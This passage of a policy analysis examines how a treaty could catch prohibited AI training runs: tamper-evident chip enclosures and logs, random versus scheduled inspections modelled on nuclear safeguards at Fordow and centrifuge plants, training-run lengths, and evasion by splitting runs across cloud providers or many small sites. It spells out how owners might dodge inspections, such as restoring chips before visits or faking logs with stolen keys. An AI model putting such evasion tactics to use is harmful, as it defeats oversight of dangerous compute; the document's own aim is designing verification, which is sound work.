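An owner gains almost nothing by restoring only half the chips, because a small sample will still include an unrestored one. In this example, inspectors are as likely to catch the tampering if the owner gets a week's notice as if the owner gets two hours', but 16 days' notice is as bad for them as a year's.

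If the owner can reverse the tampering with software on all the chips at once, however, restoration might take less than an hour, and even two hours' notice of an inspection would be too long. An owner can also apply software tampering to a whole stock of chips overnight, so the fastest breakout may be the hardest to find afterwards.

An owner who learns in advance which chips the inspectors want could restore only those. Shavit's scheme lets the owner send the chosen servers to a neutral site. In his example the monthly sample is 64 chips. If the owner received a list of them, one technician could restore them in two working days, at 15 minutes each, and leave the other 99,936 as they are. For a sample to represent the stock, the inspectors would have to choose the chips on arrival and then watch or seal them until the examination.

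### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants had this problem decades earlier. Pipes join the centrifuges into groups called cascades. An operator can change the connections between cascades so that a plant for reactor fuel produces weapons-grade uranium, and can later change them back.

*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) estimates that a large commercial plant with eight identical units could make enough material for about 17 bombs in a month if the operator rearranged one unit and fed it low-enriched uranium from the other seven. The estimate leaves out the time needed to rearrange the pipes and assumes the plant already has ten days' production in store.

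Letting inspectors into the centrifuge halls is the obvious answer, but the technology's owners don't want visitors to learn how it works. In November 1980 six holders of the technology and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to find a compromise. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the participants judged "limited-frequency unannounced access" the best solution for commercial plants in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They reached this conclusion on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*.

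Under this rule inspectors can enter the cascade halls at short notice, look at the equipment, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. The notice period is usually described as two hours. The IAEA glossary doesn't give a number, but some national law does. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* requires access to a facility within two hours in an unannounced inspection. The German text counts this time from the announcement and the English version from the inspectors' arrival, which could matter if the team announces itself before it travels. Two hours is enough time for an operator to cover sensitive equipment, but probably far too little to return a rearranged hall to its declared layout.

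*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), a US contribution to the project, shows how the participants weighed access against secrecy. Gordon and colleagues narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, to ten candidate strategies. Inspectors who carried their own instruments into the cascades would need to go in every week to every month, while those who installed fixed monitors there might need to go in only once a quarter to once a year. These estimates were preliminary and could change with several factors, including the delay before inspectors get in. Gordon and colleagues also considered having a plant employee carry the inspectors' camera around the hall, but rejected the idea because the employee could misrepresent where the camera was. An inspector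 who relies on a chip owner's staff to collect evidence has the same problem.

Fixed cameras inside the halls would have reduced the need for surprise inspections, but operators or governments typically don't allow such cameras (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*).

An operator could also try to get around unannounced access by telling the IAEA that a unit was going offline for maintenance and rearranging it during that time. Goldston and colleagues argue that if this happened often, following up every notice would be onerous for inspectors. They suggest unattended devices to show when a visit was worthwhile, such as electronic seals on the points where somebody could connect new pipes, and sensors for the gas that escapes when somebody opens a pipe. The devices would need extremely low false alarm rates. Data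 centres would produce even more maintenance notices, because AI chips break down often, as Meta found with Llama 3.

### What inspectors found at Fordow

On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant built inside a mountain. They found that Iran had connected two cascades of advanced centrifuges in a substantially different way from what it had declared. The cascades were producing uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to tell the agency about the change in advance, and it hadn't done so. Iranian officials at first blamed an inspector's mistake.

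Samples the inspectors took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the process. A few months later the IAEA said it had no further questions about the particles.

The case is good evidence that surprise visits can reveal a change in pipework, but it doesn't show that Iran meant to reverse the change before the next visit. Fordow was also inspected much more closely than the Hexapartite rule provides for, because that rule covers plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less. At a commercial plant with a few surprise visits a year, the same connection could have gone unnoticed for months.

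The samples from Fordow also show why tampering is easier to detect with uranium than with chips. Enriched particles stick to surfaces, so an operator who had put the pipes back might still have failed an inspection weeks later. Sampling can't reveal the rearrangement immediately, though, because the plant contains no uranium above its normal enrichment level until later. A prohibited training run leaves no such particles at all, so designers have to build a lasting trace into the chip or its enclosure, or keep one somewhere else.

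### Traces the owner can't remove

A one-way fuse is a microscopic link in a chip that a circuit can burn through and nobody can easily rejoin. Some Samsung phones burn one if the owner installs unofficial system software, and the phone then permanently loses its secure work area. A row of fuses can also serve as a counter that only goes up. On a governed chip, it could count how often somebody had opened the enclosure or record the oldest firmware version the chip may run. If inspectors write down the count at each visit, a higher number proves that the event has happened since the previous visit. The count doesn't show what the chip computed, and it includes only the events that the designers connected to the fuses, so an attack that avoided the detection circuit would leave them intact.

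Erased keys are simpler to check for. Inspectors send the chip a random number and ask for a reply that only its secret key can produce. If a tamper-responsive enclosure has erased the key, the chip can't reply, and the owner can't restore the key unless somebody kept a copy. An erased key proves that the enclosure reacted to something, though the cause may have been a flat battery or a faulty sensor. A working key doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the chip. Shavit warns that an attacker might extract a chip's keys and use them to fake its logs.

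Some designs don't store a key but compute it from tiny irregularities in the enclosure's material, which differ between enclosures because no factory can control them. Cutting through the wall would change the irregularities, and a repaired wall would produce the wrong key. To hide the tampering, the owner would have to reproduce the original wall almost exactly. A correct reply to the inspectors therefore indicates that the enclosure is the original and is undamaged. But heat and age also change materials, so designers have to allow for some drift, and the more they allow, the larger the damage that could pass as ageing.

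These three designs show whether somebody interfered with the hardware. None of them would reveal software tampering that left the enclosure closed and the keys in place, so inspectors also need a record of what the chip did.

Shavit describes two places to keep such a record. The chip can store the fingerprints of its snapshots in memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits data centres with no outside connection. Or it can sign each fingerprint, send it to a server that the inspectors trust, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The owner can't delete fingerprints from that server, so the restoration time for that part of the evidence is infinite.

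The server would also detect missing reports. If each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, 1,000 working chips should send about 100 fingerprints a day. The chance that none arrives in a day by luck is e^(−100), effectively zero. A prolonged gap would therefore show that the chips were off or that somebody had stopped the reports, and power meters could help distinguish the two. This wouldn't work against an owner who had stolen the keys and could send false fingerprints.

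The snapshots have to come at random moments for the same reason visits do. A snapshot proves only that a particular set of numbers was in the chip's memory. Shavit points out that an owner who knew when the next one was due could replace the real weights with fake ones just beforehand.

Shavit also warns that an owner might put off updating the chips' firmware until shortly before an inspection. The inspectors would then find the correct version, with logging switched on and an empty log. Fuses that stop the owner from going back to older firmware wouldn't help, because they show which version the chip runs but not when it was installed. He proposes making the chips report remotely, well before the inspection, that they have the new version. With that date on record, an empty log would be suspicious, because a chip that has run the logging firmware for 90 days has only about a 1 in 8,000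 chance of having no snapshots.

The IAEA uses a similar method at some fuel plants. The operator sends declarations to an electronic mailbox in near real time, so it has to commit to them before it knows when an inspector will come to check. Shavit suggests the same for training runs. The chip would log a fingerprint of the planned data and settings at the start, before anyone could know what later snapshots would contain. He adds that this is hard to extend to training in which the model generates its own data along the way.

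All of these records depend on the company that writes the firmware. If the chipmaker and the owner colluded, as a state and its national chip firm might, the firmware could contain a hidden way to turn logging off. Shavit suggests, as a partial solution, that chip designers use open-source security components that other countries can examine.

An owner could also hide tampering by moving the tampered chips out of a building during a visit and claiming that they were at another site or in transit. Nuclear inspectors call a version of this borrowing, in which two plants pass the same material between them so that it gets counted at both. The IAEA responds by inspecting the plants at the same time or within a short period. Chips have serial numbers, so an owner couldn't easily pass one chip off as two, but could still keep tampered chips away from inspectors. Baker treats chips diverted to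 undeclared places and chips tampered with at known places as separate problems for inspectors, and moving tampered chips during a visit combines them. Besides visiting all of an owner's sites at once, inspectors could forbid movements while they are there, or monitor the gates, as they did under the 1987 missile treaty.

### Fixed and random visits

If traces of the tampering last until inspectors arrive, fixed inspections every 90 days with a 30-day response are enough to stop 100,000 H100s from finishing the Grok 4 training run.

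If the owner can remove the traces of tampering, inspectors on the same schedule never find anything. The owner restores the chips just before day 90, passes the inspection, frees them again and resumes the run from the last checkpoint. Even if freeing the stock and restoring it took 16 days each, the run would finish around day 204 instead of day 165, after two clean inspections.

Now suppose the inspectors come without warning on randomly chosen days, with a one-in-90 chance of a visit on any given day. The average gap is still 90 days, but the chance that nobody comes for d days is:

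e^(−d ÷ 90)

A 165-day run has a 16 per cent chance of finishing before inspectors arrive. If the response takes 30 days, inspectors have to arrive within the first 135 days to stop the run, and the chance of that is 78 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent of cases, they find the tampering too late to stop the run.

The table compares inspectors' chances of arriving in time across owners of different sizes. It assumes that owners tamper with the chips overnight and get too little notice of random visits to restore them.

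| Freed H100s | Fixed 90-day visits, lasting traces | Fixed 90-day visits, removable traces | Random visits averaging 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Always in time | Never | 78 per cent |
| 200,000 | Never | Never | 44 per cent |
| 500,000 | Never | Never | 3 per cent |

Random visits do better than fixed ones against 200,000 chips, even when the traces of tampering last. A fixed visit on day 90 comes after the 83-day run has ended, while a random one may come in the first week.

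More frequent visits improve the odds but get expensive. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping the owner of 100,000 chips in time, inspectors would have to visit every 45 days on average, or about eight times a year. For 200,000 chips, they would have to visit every 18 days on average, or about 21 times a year. Spreading the run over several sites would make the inspectors' job easier. If they made random visits to each of four sites, averaging one every 90 days per site, and tampering at any site exposed the run, the chance of stopping a run on 100,000 chips in time would rise above 99 per cent.

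Inspection dates have to remain unpredictable after each visit. If every site gets one visit on a random day in each quarter, an owner whose visit falls on 10 January knows that nobody will come back before April. The IAEA distinguishes random inspections, whose dates it chooses by chance, from short-notice ones. If restoration takes 16 days, a random date that the owner learns three weeks ahead is no better than a fixed one.

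A serious flaw of random visits is that some gaps will be very long. If 1,000 data centres were each visited once every 90 days on average, then from any given date about 370 would wait more than 90 days for the next visit, and about 50 would wait more than 270 days. In those data centres, inspectors would not find even tampering that left permanent marks until long after the run had ended.

A maximum gap between visits solves that problem. If visits stay random but inspectors must come once 120 days have passed since the last one, they always arrive within the 135 days that are safe for 100,000 chips, provided the tampering leaves lasting traces. An owner who can remove the traces can predict the compulsory visit, clean up before it and resume afterwards. That owner still needs 165 days of computing during which a surprise visit is possible, so the inspectors keep their 78 per cent chance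 of arriving in time. The maximum gap raises the average number of visits to each site from about 4.1 a year to 5.5.

The IAEA already uses both scheduled and random inspections at enrichment plants. Durst and colleagues report that inspectors come either every month on dates arranged in advance or three to six times a year at random and at short notice. In both cases they also do a full stocktaking at least once a year, which can take ten inspectors five working days. The standard safeguards agreement lets the agency make some of its routine inspections without notice, to supplement the others.

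## How long a prohibited training run takes

Inspections months apart can stop a training run only if the run lasts for months. The 165-day estimate used so far for a run the size of Grok 4's assumes 100,000 H100s working at 35 per cent of full speed. Recorded run lengths are of the same order, but companies chose them for commercial reasons and did not have to finish before an inspection.

### Run lengths on record

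Epoch AI keeps a table of training times for notable models, from which these are taken:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days |
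| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days |

Six models in the full table used more than 10^25 FLOP, and each took between 89 and 104 days to train. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, yet xAI trained it in five fewer days.

A separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020 finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Much of that growth seems to have come before 2023, because the largest runs since then have hardly changed in length. Six runs are too few to settle whether the trend has stopped, and the latest in the table dates from July 2025.

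The table gives no length for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. Finishing it in 90 days would have required about 184,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of full speed. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 site had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, so a run of ordinary length is plausible. An owner with 100,000 chips would train more slowly than frontier companies usually do.

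### Why companies stop at a few months

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now, or wait and use better chips and methods. Suppose the computing that a developer can usefully do per day grows at a steady rate g, and that whatever the developer has at the start stays fixed for the whole run. If the deadline is D years away and the developer waits s years before starting, the total is proportional to:

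e^(g × s) × (D − s)

A run that must finish by a set date gets the most effective computing if it lasts 1 ÷ g years, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing per dollar. Faster progress therefore makes shorter runs better. Epoch currently estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Adding the natural logarithms of these rates gives a g of about 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

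The best length depends on what g includes. *The Longest Training Run*, an earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis, put it at about three and a half years when counting only improvement in chips, and nine months when also counting growth in companies' budgets. Adding algorithms gives the limit of four and a half months mentioned earlier. Epoch now leaves budgets out, because engineers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started. If the 1.4-times trend continued, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, though the plausible dates range from August 2025 to September 2029.

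None of this puts a lower limit on the length of a run. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B in 180 days using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. ByteDance, working with Peking University, trained a model called MegaScale in 21 days using 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The difference comes mostly from how many chips a developer uses at once and how fast they are. Epoch AI attributes the growth of frontier training compute to the number of chips, which grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs (1.53) and the speed of each chip (1.41). If runs stopped getting longer, developers could keep scaling up by buying more chips or linking several sites.

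### The clusters that exist

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year.

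The record now belongs to Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI, the former xAI, owns. Its computing power equals that of 1.5 million H100s, fifteen times the stock in the standard example. At 35 per cent of full speed, the Grok 4 run would take these sites:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger (November 2026) | About 105,000 | 157 days |
| Meta Prometheus (May 2026) | 760,000 | 22 days |
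| Colossus 2 (November 2026) | 1,500,000 | 11 days |
| Meta Hyperion (planned for January 2028) | 3,700,000 | 4.5 days |

The Horinger figure follows from an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Under a treaty between the United States and China, quarterly inspections with a 30-day response would be enough for Horinger but far too slow for Memphis.

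An operator rarely gives a whole site to one run. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, facilities can run many jobs at once or divide their chips among several users. A company needs chips for its customers and researchers, though a government in a hurry could put the run ahead of both.

A state could also pool several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes work by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A state with a tenth of that capacity would need 11 days for the Grok 4 run if the links between sites did not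 reduce efficiency.

Inspectors get some warning of how large the chip stock will become. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch already tracks sites like Hyperion through permits and satellite images. An agreement could set a site's inspection intervals before the chips arrive.

### A fixed capability or a moving frontier

Whether runs will still last for months in two years depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. The table starts from the 165-day run and assumes the owner's computing power grows 2.5-fold each year.

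| What the limit follows | Change in FLOP needed each year | Run after one year | Run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability | Falls to a third | 22 days | 3 days |
| A fixed number of FLOP | None | 66 days | 26 days |
| The moving frontier | Rises fivefold | 330 days | 660 days |

If the limit is tied to a fixed capability, then after about ten months a prohibited run takes less time than a 30-day response, and no inspection schedule can stop it. Quarterly inspections fail after about two months.

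If the limit instead rises with the leading developers, the run gets longer. No one would choose to train for 330 or 660 days, so a cheater would add chips. At the faster growth rate of the largest sites, the run would take about 250 days after a year, close to Epoch's best length. An owner that starts with 1.5 million chips is still a problem under this rule, since its run would lengthen only from 11 days to 22.

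The choice depends on whether a capability is dangerous in itself or only while the defenders lack it. Aarne and Petrie, who would govern the moving frontier, count on the defenders having better models. Seferis and Fist (2026) rely on the same idea in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They aim to slow evasion rather than make it impossible, so that a run that normally takes about 100 days would take an evader three years or more, by which time the state of the art will have moved on.

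That is a good defence against a company that wants to overtake its rivals, but it does little about a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Such a model would be about as dangerous if it arrived three years late, unless governments had used the time to prepare. MIRI's position requires a fixed capability threshold, because it expects human extinction whether or not somebody else has a better model.

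A treaty might slow the trends that shorten training runs. Robi Rahman, the MIRI researcher who wrote *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that under MIRI's draft agreement algorithms would improve by 50 per cent a year, hardware by 6 per cent and investment by 3 per cent. At those rates, a run to a fixed capability would fall from 165 days to 101 after one year and 62 after two, which would still leave time for monthly inspections and a 30-day response. But Rahman chose the rates after corresponding with the people who drafted the agreement, and nobody has tried to slow algorithmic progress by treaty.

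### Three times a year or sixty

The 3 in these calculations is the most common estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and it may be much too low.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 times a year.

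The agreement offers limited reassurance because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running finished models, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to train. It used the prices of completing benchmarks, restricted the comparison to open models so that competition between sellers wouldn't distort it, and divided out the falling price of hardware.

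Epoch's own range for improvement in training is 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, put models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. It found faster improvement than earlier work had, but its results were broadly consistent with that work.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. For each level of ability on a standard index, it takes the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach that level, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute falls. The weighted average across levels is a fall of about 60-fold a year, or a halving about every two months.

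The average uses subjective weights, and a few models with unusual compute figures pull it up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* prefers the median to the mean because outliers affect it less, and points to the estimates for middle levels of ability without the most suspect models, which are 16× to 26× per year. It expects its estimate to be too low because many commercial models are missing, as their compute isn't public.

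| Efficiency gain per year | Run after one year, stock capped at 100,000 chips | After two years, capped | After one year, stock growing 2.5 times | After two years, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 55 days | 18 days | 22 days | 3 days |
| 6 times | 28 days | 5 days | 11 days | 18 hours |
| 16 times | 10 days | 15 hours | 4 days | 2.5 hours |
| 60 times | 3 days | 1 hour | 1 day | 11 minutes |

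The shortest times are theoretical, because nobody could split such a small run efficiently over so many chips. Even so, if the compute needed for a run fell 16-fold a year, a cap on chips wouldn't keep quarterly inspections frequent enough for even one year.

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 probably comes from differences in what the figures measure. The lower figures describe general progress, while MIRI's describes how efficiently later developers can match earlier results. These developers know the goal is reachable, and they may have better data, including text from stronger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. It also says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by close to a factor of ten.

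The right rate for a treaty depends on where it sets the limit. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, far below what companies have already used, so a cheater would be catching up and the higher rates apply. If the limit were at or above the frontier, a cheater would have no stronger model to learn from, and a rate of about 3 to 6 times a year seems more reasonable.

### Starting from a model that already exists

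An owner who wants a particular ability may not need a full training run. Developers routinely fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on a narrower set of data. MIRI's draft would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training from scratch. At 35 per cent of full speed, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in a little over three days. The 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep unregistered would need about seven months.

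Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt problems and adjusting its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in Nature in 2025 that it had turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 with about 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is about twelve days on the 512 chips it used. If the chips ran at 35 per cent of full speed, the training took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6 per cent of the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train V3.

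Reinforcement learning doesn't always take so little compute. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. A developer trying to train a frontier model this way may still need a run that lasts months.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can take even less computing. In January 2025 a team led by Niklas Muennighoff trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Most of its ability came from the large amount of computing that Alibaba had already used to train the open model and Google had used to train the Gemini model.

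Inspection intervals make no difference to a run that takes 26 minutes, or to one that takes twelve days if a response takes 30 days. Governments worried about abilities within reach of these methods would have to control who gets the weights and outputs of strong models. The timing argument applies to abilities well beyond those of any model the chip owner can obtain, because the owner would still need a very large training run to develop them. Nobody has shown where that boundary lies, and it moves whenever someone publishes the weights of a better model.

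### Splitting the run among cloud providers

Seferis and Fist compare an evader who splits a run among cloud providers to a money launderer who breaks up a deposit to avoid a bank's reporting rules. The simplest method is to train the model in stages, each at a different provider and starting from the weights the previous stage produced. An evader could also run parts of the job at several providers at once, or disguise the training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

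They think regulators could probably detect all of these if fewer than ten providers were able to host frontier training, and if those providers checked their customers' identities, recorded basic measurements such as chip use and network traffic, and reported large jobs to a central body. Providers already collect most of the data, but the reporting would need several governments to cooperate.

Recognising a training job from such measurements works well when nobody is hiding it. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but lower accuracy when training is split between providers. Ansari also reports that no one has systematically tested the method on users who disguise their work.

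### Training spread over many small sites

A more determined evader would buy the chips and spread them across small sites. Rahman models a developer who keeps every site below the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft and connects the sites over ordinary broadband at 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre.

DiLoCo is a family of techniques for training one model across several sites. Each site, or small group of sites, trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. It then sends a compressed summary of its changes to the others, and all of them continue from the average. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work. With hundreds of copies, this can waste 85 per cent of the computing.

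Small sites also have little memory, which limits the size of the model they can train. An evader with a lot of compute therefore ends up training a small model for far too long, and gets a worse result than a data centre would from the same FLOP. So Rahman also calculates how much compute an ordinary, well-planned run would need to produce a model of the same quality.

| Computing achieved (FLOP) | Small sites | Cost of hardware | Ordinary run of equal quality (FLOP) |
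|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row actually achieves 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because two sites slightly overshoot the target.

An evader could pass the limit in MIRI's draft with 32 H100s in two places. Passing 10^26 FLOP would take about 75,000 H100s, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from an ordinary run of GPT-4's size. If governments care more about capability than the FLOP count, large scattered runs are less of a threat than their size suggests.

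Each of these runs may last up to 740 days. Rahman gets that limit by applying the 1 ÷ g formula to the slow growth rates expected under the treaty. In a single data centre, 75,000 H100s at 35 per cent of full speed would do 10^26 FLOP in 44 days. Spreading the chips out therefore gives governments many more months to find them.

Rahman says that six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds by wide margins, but that doesn't follow for the cheapest arrangements, which only just reach their targets in two years. To finish in six months, an evader would need at least four times the hardware for the same FLOP, and more copies would waste more of the compute.

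The estimates come from a simulator, and most of the runs it models are much larger than the largest real run of this kind. That run, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion weights over the internet and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It did better than the simulator's original settings assumed. But the figures for wasted work come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion weights, and Rahman considers the results above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

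### The memory threshold

MIRI's draft originally used computing speed alone to decide which clusters owners must register. Older chips such as Nvidia's A100 have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty 80-gigabyte A100s fall just below the threshold, which is the combined speed of 16 H100s. But they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, three times as much as the H100s, and can train a much larger model.

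Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would shrink the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 per cent more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which announced the change in April, says the cost of frontier-scale models would nearly double. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would remain exempt.

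The change makes little difference to the smallest runs, because the two sites that pass 10^24 FLOP use 16 H100s each and already comply.

### How somebody would notice

Internet traffic is a poor clue to a prohibited run. Each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, well below the speed of an average American household's connection, and the evader could encrypt the data and vary its timing. If connections were limited to 10 megabits per second, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But Rahman rejects a cap on speeds because an evader could easily pay for a better line and ordinary users wouldn't accept the cap.

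People are a better source of information, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the chips at every site, and any of them could report the operation. Rahman points to the American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would similarly reward reports of chip smuggling. Large purchases would also attract financial investigators, and a register of chips would make it harder to collect them unnoticed.

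An inspector who found one site might find evidence there of the others. But newer versions of the method can keep training when sites drop out, so Rahman recommends raiding the suspected sites at the same time.

These measures work better against private groups than against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but of little use against states, whose staff may have no safe way to report. A register that checked the chips' locations would do somewhat better against states, with a medium rating.

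MIRI's April post argues that secrecy would be impossible because an evader would need tens of thousands of sites. In Rahman's own table, even a 10^26 FLOP run needs fewer than 5,000 sites, and a 10^25 FLOP run needs 34. A few dozen trusted people could probably run 34 sites without a leak, and two people could look after the two sites that are enough to exceed the draft's limit.

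## How long it takes to stop a run after tampering is found

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about whether they could detect violations of a nuclear test ban, Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that a government tempted to cheat compares its gains with the likely consequences of being caught. Detection won't deter it if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had made the same case in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

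According to Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé's essay distinguishes measures that restore the injured country's position from measures that punish the cheat. Iklé expected restoration alone to be a weak deterrent, because a cheat who was caught would be no worse off than without an agreement.

Punishment can deter an owner who fears it even if it comes a year after a prohibited training run. But to stop the run itself, someone has to halt the chips before it finishes. The response lag, L in the timing inequality, is the time from the first sign of tampering until the chips are halted. Governments may lack the will to act, but even a willing government needs time.

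### From the first sign to the halt

The first sign of tampering might be a broken seal, a gap in the traffic record or a chip that can't produce its secret key. Somebody has to notice it and realise that it matters. With cameras and sensors, how soon that happens depends on how often people look at the data and how many false alarms they have to sort through.

Inspectors then have to confirm that somebody tampered with the chip. Checking for a missing key takes seconds, and they can repeat the test on neighbouring chips. If the tampering is subtle, a laboratory may have to open the chip, and nobody has published an estimate of how long that would take. The nearest comparison is Heinonen's estimate of three months or more for Iran.

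Other governments may need convincing too. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to build support, and many American allies concluded that they couldn't trust its evidence. He adds that governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. An agreement between two states saves some of this time because only one other government has to be convinced.

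Working out who is responsible can be slow even at a declared site. The owner may blame a faulty sensor, a rogue employee or the manufacturer, and a cloud provider may blame a customer. Governments need to know who is responsible before they punish anybody, but they don't need to know this to halt the chips, since the inspectors already know which chips have broken seals.

The decision has no set length. At the IAEA, inspectors report noncompliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the agency's board. The board then decides whether the breach is serious enough to count as noncompliance. In *Defining Noncompliance*, written when he headed Australia's nuclear safeguards office, Carlson notes that the agency has no agreed definition of the term and that its statute sets no deadline for reporting a finding to the Security Council. In his view it was clear in 2003 that Iran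 was in noncompliance, but the board made the finding only in 2006. Members worried that Iran would stop cooperating or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the Security Council might not agree on a response, so they tried to negotiate first.

Carlson also describes how a case can stall. The agency may need extra powers to find out whether a state is hiding more, but the board grants those powers only with a finding of noncompliance, and it may want the evidence before making that finding. An agreement on chips could avoid this by giving inspectors the extra access as soon as they report an anomaly.

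The last step is to halt the run. A cooperative operator can switch off a data centre within minutes. If the operator refuses, the time depends on whether someone else controls the power supply or can enter the building.

### The Iran agreement's 65 days

The 2015 agreement with Iran set a time limit for almost every step. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which contains the agreement, provides for this sequence:

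1. A state that suspects a breach takes it to the Joint Commission, where the parties to the agreement meet. The commission has 15 days to resolve the issue.
2. The foreign ministers get another 15 days. A three-member advisory board can consider the issue at the same time or in their place.
3. The commission has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion, which isn't binding.
4. If the complaining state still isn't satisfied, it can notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

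These steps take 65 days in total. Diplomats call the last one "snapback". A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto sanctions, but here the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto can only bring the sanctions back. Members also can't stall by refusing to propose a resolution, because the Council's president has to put one to a vote.

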